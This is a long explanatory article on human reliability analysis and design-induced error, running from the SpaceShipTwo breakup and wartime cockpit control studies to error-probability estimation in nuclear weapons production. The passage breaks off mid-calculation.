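# Human reliability engineering, from wartime cockpits to AI decision aids

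## What human reliability analysis studies and the terms it uses

Human reliability engineering is the study of how often people fail at tasks in technical systems, why they fail, and how design can prevent the failures or catch them in time. Its predictive branch is human reliability analysis (HRA). Analysts list the errors people could make in a particular system, look for the conditions that make those errors likely, and estimate their probability. The nuclear industry uses HRA most, but analysts have also applied it to air traffic control, oil production and cars. *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012) cites a review that counted 39 distinct HRA methods.

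### A lever moved too early

On 31 October 2014 the rocket plane SpaceShipTwo broke apart over the Californian desert, about 13 seconds after its carrier aircraft released it. The copilot died and the pilot was seriously injured. Scaled Composites, the company testing the craft for Virgin Galactic, had built it with a "feather", a tail assembly that swings upward to slow and steady the vehicle as it falls back into the atmosphere. Locks hold the feather down during the first part of the climb. The copilot was supposed to release them at Mach 1.4 (1.4 times the speed of sound), but he released them at about Mach 0.82. Near the speed of sound, the air pushes on the tail harder than the feather's actuators can resist. With the locks off, the feather swung up without a command and the structure failed.

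An accident investigator wants to explain the copilot's action. For *In-Flight Breakup During Test Flight* (2015), investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency for transport accidents, studied cockpit video and telemetry. They thought it unlikely that he had misread the display, although two acceleration readings appeared close to the Mach number in type of the same size and colour, and one of them passed through 1.4 in the second before he announced "unlocking". His training record showed no warning signs either, as nobody reported an early unlocking in the 112 simulator runs he had flown since mid-August.

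They explain the error by the conditions of the flight. The copilot had to complete three tasks from memory in roughly 25 seconds. He had a reason to hurry, because if he unlocked late, a caution message would appear at Mach 1.5, less than three seconds after the correct moment, and at Mach 1.8 the crew would have to abort. The rocket motor also subjected him to vibration and loads that he had last felt in April 2013 and that the fixed simulator could not reproduce. The NTSB judged the probable cause to be the company's failure to consider and protect against a single human error with catastrophic results.

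A human factors designer would use the same facts to change the equipment. Nothing in the cockpit physically stopped a pilot from unlocking the feather too soon, and no signal marked the right moment. After the accident, Virgin Galactic added an electromechanical device that blocks the handle during critical phases of flight, and it planned a spoken challenge and response between the two pilots before anyone moves the handle. The NTSB mentioned a milder option, an "ok to unlock" message, which would be a simple decision aid. A decision aid is a system that gives a person a recommendation, classification or warning but leaves the decision to them. Such aids can introduce new errors, including automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid when it is wrong or to miss a problem because the aid did not report it. Scaled had relied on training and procedures alone to control the hazard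 of early unlocking. Safety engineers generally rely on those last, preferring first to remove a hazard by design, then to add protective devices, then warnings.

A reliability analyst would estimate how often crews will make the same error on future flights. Scaled had done a roughly similar calculation in 2011 using a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Its engineers recognised that an uncommanded movement of the feather during the climb would be catastrophic. They calculated that, once a pilot had released the locks, the feather could move only if both the left and right actuation systems failed, and that the probability of this met their limit of one in a million. The tree had no branch for a pilot releasing the locks at the wrong time, because the engineers had assumed that trained pilots would always release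 them correctly.

A rough calculation suggests how much that assumption mattered. Boring puts the ordinary failure probability for skilled actions at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. If the lower figure applies and, generously, only one such error in a hundred happens at a dangerous speed, the chance of losing the vehicle this way is 1 in 100,000 per flight. That is ten times the company's limit, without counting hardware failures. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody had measured the rate of this particular error, but almost any plausible value would have changed the result. The NTSB's chairman, Christopher Hart, told reporters that "even the best-trained human on their best day can make mistakes", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Virgin Galactic crash*.

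### What counts as an error

In human reliability analysis (HRA), a human error is an action or omission that reduces the safety or success of a system. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) expresses the same idea in terms of engineering tolerances, defining an error as an action outside the limits that the system can accept. Whether an action is an error therefore depends on the system as much as on the person. For example, pulling the same handle is correct at Mach 1.4 but an error at Mach 0.82.

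The definition assigns no blame, for a practical reason. Swain and Guttmann, who wrote the handbook for the first formal HRA method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), thought that blaming a worker's character stirs up emotions that make it hard to agree on the right correction. In their experience, when technicians skipped a written procedure, it was nearly always awkward to use, though a manager might have called the technicians careless. They traced most errors in well-organised workplaces to equipment, procedures and management practices, and comparatively few to the individual. They also excluded sabotage, because a saboteur intends the harm.

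An error need not cause damage. Swain and Guttmann count it as an error when an operator spills coffee beside a control panel, even if the coffee lands on the floor, because the next cup may land on the panel. There is often a chance to detect and correct an error before it causes harm, which is called recovery. The SpaceShipTwo crew had very little chance of recovery because the workload was so high that the pilot did not cross-check the unlocking speed, and the feather was already rising about two seconds after the copilot began to move the handle. Boring points out in *Human Reliability Analysis in Cognitive Engineering and System Design* that an operator can also recover a system whose hardware has failed, so an analysis that counts only the harm people do will misjudge their contribution.

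Analysts classify errors by what a person visibly did. An error of omission is a failure to do something required, while an error of commission is doing something wrongly or doing something that nobody required. Swain and Guttmann list extra acts, steps out of order and badly timed steps separately because their causes often differ, but treat them all as forms of commission. The copilot's early unlocking of the feather was therefore an error of commission. Forgetting to unlock it would have been an error of omission, which Scaled had guarded against well with a caution light, an aural alert and an abort rule. Omissions are easier to foresee because the procedure lists every step that somebody could leave out. There is no comparable list of the extra things a person might do, and Swain and Guttmann called these extraneous acts the weak link in HRA.

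A separate classification distinguishes errors by what the person meant to do. In a slip, the intention is right but the action is wrong, as when an operator reaches for one switch and turns the similarly labelled one next to it. In a mistake, the person acts as intended but the intention is wrong, as when an operator misunderstands an order and faithfully performs the wrong procedure. *State of science* (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021) traces the modern distinction through the psychologists Donald Norman and James Reason. In 1981 Norman described slips as actions not executed as intended. In 1990 Reason grouped slips with lapses, such as a forgotten step, and divided mistakes into those that come from misapplied or bad rules and those that come from incomplete understanding.

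The SpaceShipTwo copilot probably made a slip or a lapse. The two pilots had gone over the Mach 1.4 figure several times, and the pilot repeated it shortly before the rocket fired. The NTSB thought that time pressure had led the copilot to recall his tasks in the wrong order, which resembles a pattern in Norman's scheme in which a prepared action is triggered at the wrong moment. The type of error affects the remedy. Better instruction might have saved him if he had believed that Mach 0.8 was the correct speed, but someone who already knows the right speed gains little from hearing it again. A blocked handle helps in both cases.

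Some researchers doubt that "human error" is a useful category. Read and colleagues argue that accidents emerge from interactions across a whole system, sometimes while everyone in it is performing normally, and they report the criticism that counting errors encourages managers to see people as unreliable parts to control or replace. French, of Manchester Business School, notes that HRA did at first treat the person like any other component. Yet Scaled's engineers went wrong by leaving the pilot's error out of their calculation, and an analyst who had included it would have had a reason to redesign the handle. The objection seems strongest against analyses that stop once they have found an error, and weaker when analysts also look for the conditions that produced it.

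### From a task to a probability

The central quantity in HRA is the human error probability (HEP), the chance that a person fails at a defined task. Ideally it comes from a count:

HEP = number of errors of a given type ÷ number of opportunities for that error

The reliability of a task is 1 minus its human error probability (HEP). An operator who misreads a gauge 3 times in 1,000 readings has an HEP of 0.003 and a reliability of 0.997. Good counts of errors and attempts are hard to get. Three of SpaceShipTwo's powered flights included the unlocking task, and one crew unlocked too early, which gives an HEP of one in three. The copilot's simulator record gives an HEP of zero, though some runs may not have included the task. Neither figure would help much in predicting the next hundred flights, because the first rests on three trials and the second comes from a simulator that didn't reproduce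 the vibration and loads that probably contributed to the error.

Counts like these are scarce, so Swain and Guttmann derived most of their probabilities from similar tasks or from their own judgement, and gave each one a range. An entry of 0.01 (0.002 to 0.02) means their best estimate was one failure in a hundred, and they thought there was about a 10 percent chance that the true value lay outside the range.

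An HEP also applies to a particular set of conditions. A performance shaping factor (PSF) is any condition that raises or lowers the error probability, such as time pressure, training, the layout of a display or the clarity of a procedure. Some PSFs are external to the person, and others, such as skill and expectation, are internal. Nearly all the factors in the NTSB's explanation of the copilot's action are PSFs, although the NTSB used other names for them.

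HRA is usually part of a larger calculation. In a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), engineers combine the failure probabilities of equipment and people to estimate the risk of an accident. They break a sequence of events into points that can each end in success or failure. The failure probability for a valve or a pump comes from engineering knowledge, while HRA is used to estimate it where the sequence depends on an operator.

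Boring divides the work of an HRA into three phases:

1. **Modelling.** The analyst breaks the job into steps, a procedure known as task analysis, and places the human actions that matter in the PRA. No agreed standard says how finely to divide a job, which makes results from different methods hard to compare.
2. **Identification.** The analyst decides which PSFs bear on each action. A guide sponsored by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lists 15 to consider as a minimum, while individual methods use anything from a single factor to 50.
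3. **Quantification.** The analyst assigns the HEP. Many methods start from a nominal value for the type of task and multiply it by a number for each PSF. If the nominal HEP is 0.001 and poor procedures carry a multiplier of 10, the adjusted HEP is 0.01.

The order of the phases varies. In the other paper, Boring puts identification first, so the analyst finds possible errors through task analysis and then fits them into the risk model. An analyst can also stop before the third phase and produce a qualitative HRA, which lists likely errors and their causes without probabilities. That may be enough for a designer. If Scaled's engineers had written "pilot unlocks too early" on such a list, they would have had the essential warning.

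Human reliability analysis (HRA) can be retrospective or prospective. In a retrospective HRA, analysts study a past accident to determine whether it was a freak event or one to expect again under the same conditions. In a prospective HRA, they examine something that has not happened yet, such as how a control room crew would perform during an earthquake.

### Human factors, HRA and the wartime origin story

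Human factors, which many countries call ergonomics, is the discipline of designing machines, tasks and workplaces to fit human capacities and limits. It shares its subject with HRA, and the two developed in close contact, but their methods differ. Boring associates human factors with design and observation, and HRA with risk assessment and prediction. A human factors researcher typically watches people use a particular interface and recommends changes to it. An HRA analyst more often uses expert knowledge of how an existing plant runs to estimate the chance that its operators will fail in a particular accident sequence. Human reliability engineering, in the broad sense, needs both, because engineers can use the estimates to decide which errors deserve attention first, then use observation and redesign to address them.

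Human factors and HRA have found it hard to supply each other with what they need. Human factors experiments often measure workload or an operator's awareness of the situation, and neither converts directly into an HEP. Julius Persensky, who led human factors research at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, complained that HRA had never clearly specified which data it needed. He also pointed to the rarity of errors. If an error occurs once in a thousand attempts, a study with 50 participants who each try the task once will most likely record none. The two fields have also come to publish more separately, and a major HRA paper is now more likely to appear in *Reliability Engineering and System Safety* than in *Human Factors*.

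Wartime work on cockpits established the study of design-induced error, meaning errors that the design of equipment makes more likely. Research psychologists brought in during the Second World War to speed up the training of fighter pilots found that well-trained pilots kept making errors with the cockpit controls, so they began to recommend changes to the controls. The probabilistic method came from efforts to make weapons reliable in the 1950s and 1960s, and then from nuclear power. The usual origin story traces both disciplines to the war and leaves out these later sources.

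## Wartime cockpits and the redesign of controls that pilots confused

For most of the Second World War, air forces tried to prevent pilots' errors by choosing better pilots and training them more thoroughly. Fitts (1949) recalled in *Psychological Aspects of Equipment Design* that psychologists usually took the engineers' designs as settled and only helped people adapt to them. Viteles and Thompson (1943) wrote *Photography in the Analysis of Aircraft Pilot Performance*, about recording how pilots flew, while working for the Committee on Selection and Training of Aircraft Pilots.

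The policy was practical because a commander can change an entrance test or a syllabus without rebuilding thousands of aircraft. Roscoe (1997) makes this point in *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology*, though he thinks design can produce the largest and most abrupt improvements. By the summer of 1945, the aviation psychology programme of the US Army Air Forces employed about 200 officers, 750 enlisted men and 500 civilians. The air force still lost more than half as many pilots in training accidents as in combat, according to a post-war newspaper article, *Show Pilot Error Causes Most Air Crashes*. Carefully selected and fully trained pilots also continued to make errors that selection could not remove.

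### Fatigue in the Cambridge cockpit

British psychologists turned to equipment earlier, in 1939, when Frederic Bartlett's group at Cambridge University, which became the Applied Psychology Unit, began to study design problems in aircraft and armoured vehicles. Roscoe names Kenneth Craik, Margaret Vince and W. E. Hick among those who studied how the design of controls affects steering, including which way a pointer should move when the operator moves a lever. Their colleague Norman Mackworth studied vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare signals.

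Craik also built the Cambridge cockpit, a stationary mock-up with instruments that responded to the pilot's controls. It is generally described as a Spitfire cockpit. In fatigue experiments that G. C. Drew reported in 1940, pilots flew it on instruments alone for about two hours. As they tired, they let the readings drift further from the required values before correcting them. They mistimed actions that they could still perform correctly, and they overlooked instruments less central to the task, such as the fuel gauge. Many believed they were flying as well as before. D. R. Davis, who continued the work, described some pilots who overcorrected and others who withdrew from the task.

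A test of rested pilots would have missed these errors, because the same pilot was reliable in the first hour and unreliable in the second. In human reliability analysis (HRA), fatigue is a performance shaping factor (PSF). The experiments did not show which panel or lever would suit a tired pilot better. Americans took up that question on a large scale at the end of the war. Paul Fitts led the new psychology branch at Wright Field, the army's aircraft engineering centre in Ohio. In the summer of 1945 he discussed equipment research with Bartlett many times and studied the Cambridge apparatus. He acknowledged the debt in the preface to a volume he edited, *Psychological Research on Equipment Design* (Fitts, 1947).

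### Chapanis and the wheel-shaped knob

The best-known wartime case involved the controls for the flaps and the wheels, which a crew uses within a short time of each other. Flaps are wing panels that a pilot lowers to fly slowly enough to land and raises again on the ground, while the wheels must stay down. According to Roscoe, pilots and copilots of the P-47, the B-17 and the B-25 frequently raised the wheels after landing when they meant to raise the flaps. In 1943 the army asked Lieutenant Alphonse Chapanis, then the only psychologist at Wright Field, to find out why.

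Chapanis saw that the wheel and flap controls sat side by side and in most cases were identical toggle switches or nearly identical levers. On the C-47, a transport, the two controls were in separate places and worked quite differently, and Roscoe reports that C-47 copilots never made the error. Chapanis concluded that the cockpit design was at fault. The army immediately modified several types of aircraft, putting a small rubber-tyred wheel on the end of the wheel control and a wedge on the end of the flap control.

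The new knobs suited the type of error. A copilot who confuses two levers makes a slip, and more training would do little to prevent it. If he can feel a rubber tyre on the lever, he knows which one he is holding before he pulls it and has a last chance to correct the mistake.

Roscoe says that crews of the modified aircraft stopped retracting their wheels by mistake once the knobs were in place, but the evidence is thin. He says at the start of his history that he relied largely on his own recollections and on years of correspondence with people of his generation. He doesn't give the number of landings, or the number of accidents before or after the change. His statement that C-47 copilots "never" made this mistake has the same weakness. The C-47's controls also differed from the other aircraft's in position and movement, so the comparison supports separating the controls at least as strongly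 as it supports shaping the knobs.

Accounts of the story also differ. Roscoe dates it to 1943 and places the error after landing. In the forum post *B-17 crashes due to confusing controls*, an enthusiast with the username technique72 dates it to 1942, says tired B-17 pilots raised the wheels while trying to control their speed with the flaps, and asks other members for information about the crashes. An accident on the approach and a collapse on the runway are different events with very different consequences for the crew, so a count of one cannot be used as a count of the other.

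Documents from the time show that pilots kept confusing the flap and wheel controls after the fix was introduced. In Fitts's 1947 volume, the psychologist William Jenkins calls this one of the most common accidents and says that in some aircraft the two controls were still close together, with no coding to tell them apart. He urged the authorities to decide which knob shapes should go on which controls, so there was evidently no standard yet. The newspaper article also says that most aircraft had the two controls in the same area, and that they sometimes had the same shape. Roscoe may still be right that the modified aircraft were free of the error, but Chapanis did not end the problem during the war. Roscoe says that the shaped wheel and flap controls became a worldwide standard only after the war.

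Only one of the three aircraft that Roscoe names, the P-47, was a fighter, so the case also doesn't fit well with the usual story that the discipline began with fighter pilots. The B-17 and B-25 were bombers, which carried a copilot who could misunderstand an order as well as mistake one lever for another. Chapanis was not the only researcher thinking about the shape of controls. Joseph Weitz, at the army's School of Aviation Medicine in Texas, reported experiments on coded control handles in June and December 1944 and March 1945, after discussions with Fitts and another psychologist, Arthur Melton.

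### The survey of pilots' errors

Fitts and a colleague, Captain Richard Jones, then set out to learn which errors pilots made across all their controls and instruments. They began late in 1945 and in 1947 published two analyses of the same survey, one of 460 errors in using controls and the other of 270 errors in reading instruments and signals. *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (Fitts and Jones, 1947) describes how they collected the accounts. They gave 50 pilots a list of seven questions a day or so in advance, then interviewed each one alone and recorded the conversation on magnetic wire. They interviewed another 50 in groups of five to ten. They also distributed a printed form with three of the questions to serving pilots and former pilots at universities.

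In each question, Fitts and Jones asked pilots to describe a particular event. For instruments, this was an error the pilot had made, or seen someone else make, in reading an instrument, detecting a signal or understanding instructions. They accepted only detailed firsthand accounts. The reports were anonymous, which gave pilots one less reason to hide errors. Researchers call this the critical-incident technique. It can reveal errors that never caused an accident and therefore never appeared in an accident file.

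The Mobility Forum's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (2022) summarises the conclusion that Fitts and Jones drew from the 460 control errors. What people had called pilot error came from a gap between how others assumed the work went and how pilots actually did it. *Show Pilot Error Causes Most Air Crashes* gives the main proportions for an air force study that is almost certainly the same one, since its classes match:

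| Error in using controls | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Substitution: operating the wrong control | Half |
| Adjustment: moving a control too far, too little or too slowly | Nearly a fifth |
| Forgetting to do something | Nearly a fifth |
| Moving a control the wrong way, moving it unintentionally, or being unable to reach it | The remainder |

About a fifth of the errors involved the group of handles that control the engines' power. A pilot had to move four handles in a fixed order to increase power and in the reverse order to reduce it, but few aircraft had the handles arranged in that order. Confusing the flap and wheel controls was the second most common error, at one in eight. Robert Garrett, a senior accident investigator at the Civil Aeronautics Board, proposed that manufacturers standardise all cockpits and that pilots train more. He also suggested making some controls move in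 different directions, or putting the light that shows a control's state inside its handle.

Fitts and Jones sorted the 270 instrument errors into nine classes:

| Error in reading instruments and signals | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading an instrument with several pointers, or with a pointer and a numbered window | 48 | 18% |
| Reversal: reading a movement backwards, so that the correction makes things worse | 47 | 17% |
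| Misunderstanding a hand signal, a radio signal or a warning | 37 | 14% |
| Being unable to see the markings properly | 37 | 14% |
| Mistaking one instrument for another, or failing to find it | 36 | 13% |
| Trusting an instrument that had failed | 25 | 9% |
| Misreading the scale between or at its numbers | 15 | 6% |
| Believing a bodily illusion instead of the instruments | 14 | 5% |
| Forgetting to check an instrument | 11 | 4% |

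Thirty-six pilots, 13 percent of the total, described misreading the altimeter by exactly 1,000 feet. The instrument had to cover about 40,000 feet in steps of 20, or some 2,000 intervals, on a dial less than three inches across. It used three pointers, for hundreds, thousands and tens of thousands of feet, and the pilot had to combine their readings. Most of these pilots had misread one of the smaller hands. Most also believed they were higher than they were, which is the more dangerous mistake. One B-29 pilot practising night landings flew his circuit 1,000 feet too low and hit the ground short of the runway, but managed to get airborne again and land.

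Dials with a numbered window caused a similar error for a different reason. The pointer showed the smaller units, and a disc turning behind the window showed how many full turns the pointer had made. The disc moved continuously, so when the pointer was about five-sixths of the way round, the next number already filled more of the window than the correct one. Pilots therefore tended to read 1,850 revolutions per minute as 2,850. A student flying a P-38 after an electrical failure seems to have made this error, setting his propellers to about 1,600 revolutions per minute instead of 2,600. When he had to abandon his landing and climb away, the engines could not give him enough power, and he came down in the water.

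Reversal errors raise a harder problem because the designers had a good argument for the display. The artificial horizon shows a small aircraft and a bar that stays level with the real horizon while the aircraft tilts. The designers' argument was that the bar ought to be easy to read because it moves in the cockpit exactly as the real horizon appears to move through the windscreen. Fitts and Jones report their colleague Walter Grether's explanation of why pilots misread it. When a pilot looks outside, he sees the massive horizon as fixed and his own aircraft as moving. In cloud he takes the cockpit as fixed and sees the thin bar as an object moving inside it. If he reads the bar's movement as his aircraft's, he will correct in the wrong direction. During one take-off in a B-24, the instrument showed a dive, but the pilot read it as a climb and pushed the nose further down. He realised his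 mistake only when the speed reached about 195 miles an hour and he heard the air whistling past the cabin.

Fitts and Jones thought that pilots would do better if the indicator moved with the aircraft, but they were more concerned about instruments in the same cockpit following different rules. Experiments by Melvin Warrick at Wright Field had shown that people sometimes did almost equally well with either direction of movement, as long as every instrument followed the same rule. They made many errors when they had to switch quickly between instruments that followed opposite rules. On this evidence, an engineer who improved one instrument could make the whole panel harder to use if the other instruments still followed the opposite rule.

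The 25 accounts of failed instruments, 11 of which involved the artificial horizon, resemble cases of automation bias. The pilots accepted a reading as valid because nothing on the instrument indicated that it had stopped working, and Fitts and Jones asked for research on ways to show such failures. But an automated aid often gives wrong advice while it is working normally, and a failure flag would not help with that.

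Shaped knobs do not prevent errors caused by misread signals. In six accounts of such errors, a crew member saw another reach for a control and took the movement as the signal to retract the landing gear. In five more, someone confused two hand signals, such as "raise flaps" and "retract landing gear". If a copilot mistakenly believes his captain has ordered the wheels up, the tyre on the landing gear knob only helps him find the control he intends to use.

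### Why the survey gives proportions and not rates

A human error probability (HEP) is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities for error, and Fitts and Jones had only the number of errors. Thirty-six pilots reported misreading the altimeter by 1,000 feet, but nobody knew how many times pilots had read an altimeter. The HEP would be 0.000036 if they had read it a million times in total and 0.0036 if they had read it ten thousand times, but the 13 percent in the table would be the same in both cases.

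In the instrument survey, pilots reported 47 errors in the AT-6, a trainer, and only five in the P-51, a fighter. Fitts and Jones judged that the number of errors in each type of aircraft was roughly proportional to the time pilots spent flying it, so the higher count does not mean that the AT-6 was more confusing. Fighters account for about 20 of the 250 reports that name an aircraft, so the survey, like the Chapanis case, mostly concerned other types of aircraft.

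A rough idea of how much flying took place in each condition is sometimes enough to compare error rates. Pilots reported 140 errors that happened by day and 80 by night, so 64 percent of the errors with a known time happened in daylight. If more than 64 percent of the flying was also in daylight, the error rate was higher at night. Fitts and Jones knew that most flying took place by day and concluded that errors were somewhat more likely at night. They were more confident that errors were more likely when pilots flew on instruments, which accounted for 79 of the 214 errors for which pilots gave the conditions but, they believed, a much smaller share of flying.

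Memory also distorts the number of errors reported. Of the 524 forms returned, only 187 described an error in reading an instrument, a much smaller proportion than described an error with a control. Fitts and Jones offered two explanations. Pilots may make fewer errors with instruments, or they may fail to notice such errors and find them harder to remember. The survey could not distinguish between the two. It must also have missed some of the worst cases, since a pilot who flew into the ground alone at night left no account. One pilot who reported an altimeter error said that others were already "pushing up plenty of daisies" because of it.

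Fitts and Jones also started from the assumption that many so-called pilot errors were due to the design of the instruments. The accounts they collected fit that view. First pilots made 125 of the errors, so inexperience cannot explain them all. But first pilots also did much of the flying, and a description of a pilot misreading one dial cannot show that he would have read another correctly. Fitts and Jones concluded that proper design should eliminate most of the errors, then listed their proposed improvements as research problems and hypotheses. Their survey is strong evidence of which errors occurred and how they happened, but experiments were needed to show that a new design would reduce them.

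### Testing knobs by touch

Jenkins ran such an experiment on the shapes of control knobs. His chapter in Fitts's 1947 volume gives the number of opportunities for error, which the survey lacked. He fixed 25 differently shaped plastic knobs around the edge of a turntable, some copied from existing aircraft and some new. A blindfolded pilot felt one knob for a second. Jenkins then turned the table, and the pilot felt his way from knob to knob until he thought he had found the same shape. Each of 40 pilots did this for every shape, once with a bare hand and once in a flying glove. Another 40 did the same with 22 shapes mounted horizontally.

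| | Bare hand | Flying glove |
|---|---|---|
| 25 shapes, mounted vertically | 2.9 errors per pilot (12%) | 4.8 errors per pilot (19%) |
| 22 shapes, mounted horizontally | 3.7 errors per pilot (17%) | 4.9 errors per pilot (22%) |

These percentages are true error rates, because each pilot made one attempt per shape. Among pilots who handled the 25 shapes, those with bare hands failed to recognise a shape in about 12 of every 100 attempts, so the HEP for that task was about 0.12. Gloves raised the HEP by more than half. Flying experience made no reliable difference. In the 25-shape group, pilots with more than 1,100 hours made slightly more errors than those with fewer than 900, but the gap was small enough to be chance.

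Pilots mostly confused shapes within the same family. They mixed up objects that had corners and flat faces, but seldom confused one of these with something round. Jenkins used this pattern to pick out groups of eight shapes that pilots could tell apart. Pilots never confused the best eight horizontal knobs with one another. This result slightly overstates how distinct the knobs were, because he chose the group after seeing which shapes people had confused, and those results were partly due to chance. He also tested the best eight vertical knobs together with three designed by the US Navy. Thirty pilots, again unable to see, made nine errors in 1,080 comparisons, or 0.8 percent.

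The drop from 12 percent to under 1 percent does not measure the benefit alone, because the task also changed from searching among 25 knobs to comparing two. The pilots were also not flying an aircraft at the same time. The experiment does show that the choice of shape matters greatly when touch is the only cue, and that a designer who gives every knob a different shape may still choose two that pilots confuse.

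Weitz studied what happens when someone who has learned one layout moves to another, as pilots did whenever they changed aircraft. He sat people in front of a column of four handles and a panel with a red and a green light. The position of the red light relative to the green one indicated which handle to pull, and a wrong pull delayed them by two seconds. They practised for four minutes, rested briefly and worked for another four minutes. People whose handles stayed the same made an average of 134 correct responses in the second period. When Weitz had moved the handles but kept each one's shape with its function, the average was 126, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When he had changed both position and shape, it was 116. Changing the shapes alone made hardly any difference.

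In a second experiment Weitz compared handles that all looked alike with handles that differed in shape and colour. When he moved the handles, errors rose sharply with the identical ones and stayed higher throughout the remaining trials, but did not rise significantly with the coded ones. When a screen hid the handles and people had only touch to guide them, the move slowed them considerably even with coded handles, although they still made fewer errors than people with identical handles. Shape coding therefore reduces the harm from an inconsistent layout, but a consistent layout avoids most of it. *The Coding Of Aircraft Controls* (Hunt, 1953) later set out five ways to make controls distinguishable: by shape, size, location, colour and the way they move.

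### Where the confusion persisted

A postwar accident at Shannon, Ireland, closely followed Weitz's pattern. Time's *Right Pew, Wrong Church* reports that a Pan American airliner was taxiing to the terminal after a normal landing when the pilot ordered "Flaps up". The copilot, who had flown many hours in the DC-4, reached down with his left hand and pulled the lever beside his seat, where a DC-4 has its flap lever. On this aircraft, a Constellation, that lever raised the landing gear. The wheels came up and the aircraft dropped seven feet onto the runway. Nobody was hurt, but the airline lost a $750,000 aircraft. Time reports that a safety lock meant to keep the wheels down on the ground did not work.

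Psychologists now call this a capture error, which AIN (2026) describes as a habitual action overriding a less familiar one that the person intended. The danger came from a copilot moving between two different cockpit arrangements, each of which may have been reasonable on its own. Preventing the error therefore requires manufacturers to agree on an arrangement as well as design their own cockpits well.

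In 1974 the NTSB asked for regulations to standardise the location, appearance, feel and movement of engine controls in light aircraft, modelled on those that already applied to transport aircraft. The Civil Aeronautics Board's *Aircraft Design-Induced Pilot Error* (1967) had already examined how features of aircraft could lead pilots into error. GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, later noted that the study recommended broad improvements to 35 types of aircraft. GAO's examples are stall and spin characteristics and weaknesses in fuel controls, so the study bears on design-induced error in general more than on confusion between wheel and flap controls. Federal Aviation Administration officials told GAO that manufacturers had left at least some of the weaknesses uncorrected.

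The errors that Fitts and Jones described also occurred outside military aircraft. Flach, Larish and Weinstein (1989), in *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error*, adapted the original questions for people who drove cars and used computers. The classes for control errors fitted the new accounts better than the classes for instrument errors, and drivers and computer users made very similar errors with their controls. That seems reasonable, since pressing the wrong key is similar to pulling the wrong lever, while few drivers use dials with three hands. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, flight crews have continued to select wrong switches and misread instruments since the 1940s, and must now also avoid confusing the modes of their automated systems.

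The clearest later evidence on wheels and flaps comes from light aircraft. The NTSB's *Design-Induced Landing Gear Retraction Accidents* reviewed every accident between 1975 and 1978 in which a pilot had inadvertently retracted the wheels. The Beech Bonanza and Beech Baron families made up a quarter of the single-engine and light twin-engine fleets in the comparison but had the majority of the accidents. These fleet figures finally allowed a rough comparison of accident rates. A Bonanza or Baron was, on average, at least three times as likely to have such an accident as one of the other aircraft. Heavier use could explain part of the difference, since the figures count aircraft rather than landings, but explaining all of it would require at least three times as many landings per aircraft.

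The investigators also used pilots' comments and an inspection of the cockpits to identify four features that made the error more likely. One was the horizontal bar that carried the control wheels, which hid the landing-gear and flap controls from the pilot's view and obstructed his reach. Another was the lack of a guard or latch that he would have to move before using the landing-gear control. In its 1980 recommendation letter, the NTSB traced the problems to a basic instrument panel that was then 35 years old, so its layout dated from about 1945, when Fitts and Jones were starting their interviews. The investigators recommended inexpensive corrections.

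## From counting errors to estimating their probability

Fitts and Jones's survey showed which errors pilots made, but not how much each one affected the aircraft's performance. In his August 1949 report, Fitts treated this as a question about a whole system, in which both the machine and its operator are sources of error. He credited Chapanis with the statistical reasoning.

### Adding the errors of person and machine

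Engineers can describe the typical size of an error by squaring each miss, averaging the squares and taking the square root. This is the root-mean-square error, and its square is the variance. If the operator's errors are unrelated to the machine's, the variances add:

total² = machine² + human²

In Fitts's example, the machine contributes an error of 10 and the operator an error of 50. The total error is the square root of 10² + 50², or about 51. Making the machine perfect would reduce the total by only 2 percent, to 50. Cutting the operator's error by a fifth, to 40, would reduce it by 19 percent, to about 41. Designers could therefore spend years refining the more accurate part of a system and barely reduce its total error.

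Errors are sometimes related, and then the equation needs another term:

total² = machine² + human² + 2r × machine × human

Here r is the correlation between the two errors, which ranges from −1 to 1. A system with more than two parts needs a correlation term for each pair. If r is 0.5 in Fitts's example, because the operator tends to err in the same direction as the machine, the total error rises to about 56. If r is −0.5, because the operator tends to err in the opposite direction, it falls to about 46. In the second case, perfecting the machine would raise the total to 50 unless the operator's habits also changed.

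Fitts described a study of air navigation in which Launor Carter and a colleague, Dudek, applied related statistics to records of standardised flights. They found that the accuracy of navigators' position reports depended mainly on heading, speed and wind. The largest single source of error was the correction of the compass heading, and they traced this error to one instrument, the astro-compass.

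Variance is useful for measuring errors that vary in size, such as a position report that is five miles out. It is less useful for errors that either happen or don't, such as an assembly worker wiring a part backwards. For these an engineer needs a probability, and people building nuclear weapons were the first to work out how to estimate one.

### Production errors in nuclear weapons

Sandia Corporation worked on nuclear weapons for the US Atomic Energy Commission. In *Reduction of Human Error in Industrial Production*, Rook (1962) gave two reasons why human error mattered so much there. The weapons had to be highly reliable, and their designers followed a "no field test" philosophy, so nobody could count on a later test to expose factory mistakes.

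Testing would have been a poor way to establish very high reliability in any case. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one weapon in 1,000 will fail, an engineer needs about 3,000 consecutive trials without a failure. For hardware, reliability engineers already estimated the reliability of each part and combined the estimates instead. Rook proposed doing the same for the people who assembled the weapons.

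He started from slightly more than 23,000 production defects and judged that human error had directly caused 82 percent of them. He classified what the worker had done in each case by intention and by the stage at which the act failed. The worker had meant to perform the act but got it wrong, performed it without meaning to, or left it out. The failure came in taking in information, thinking about it or carrying out the movement. Combining the two classifications gives nine categories.

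Each category suggests a remedy. If a worker swaps two wires because their purple and blue stripes look alike, the act is intentional but the information is at fault, so more distinct colours would help. If a soldering iron brushes against a wire and burns the insulation, the contact is unintentional, and Rook thought no amount of instruction would prevent it. The factory could change the tool or rearrange the work to keep the iron away from the wire.

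Rook believed that better training and motivation seldom cut errors by more than a factor of three or four once workers had reached the industrial average, but that changing the procedure could cut them by several orders of magnitude. He illustrated this with curves that he admitted were not measurements of any particular procedure.

His calculation needs three numbers for each class of error. P is the probability that one operation produces the error, F is the probability that the error makes the product fail, and n is the number of times the worker performs the operation on each unit. The probability that this class of error causes at least one failure in a unit is:

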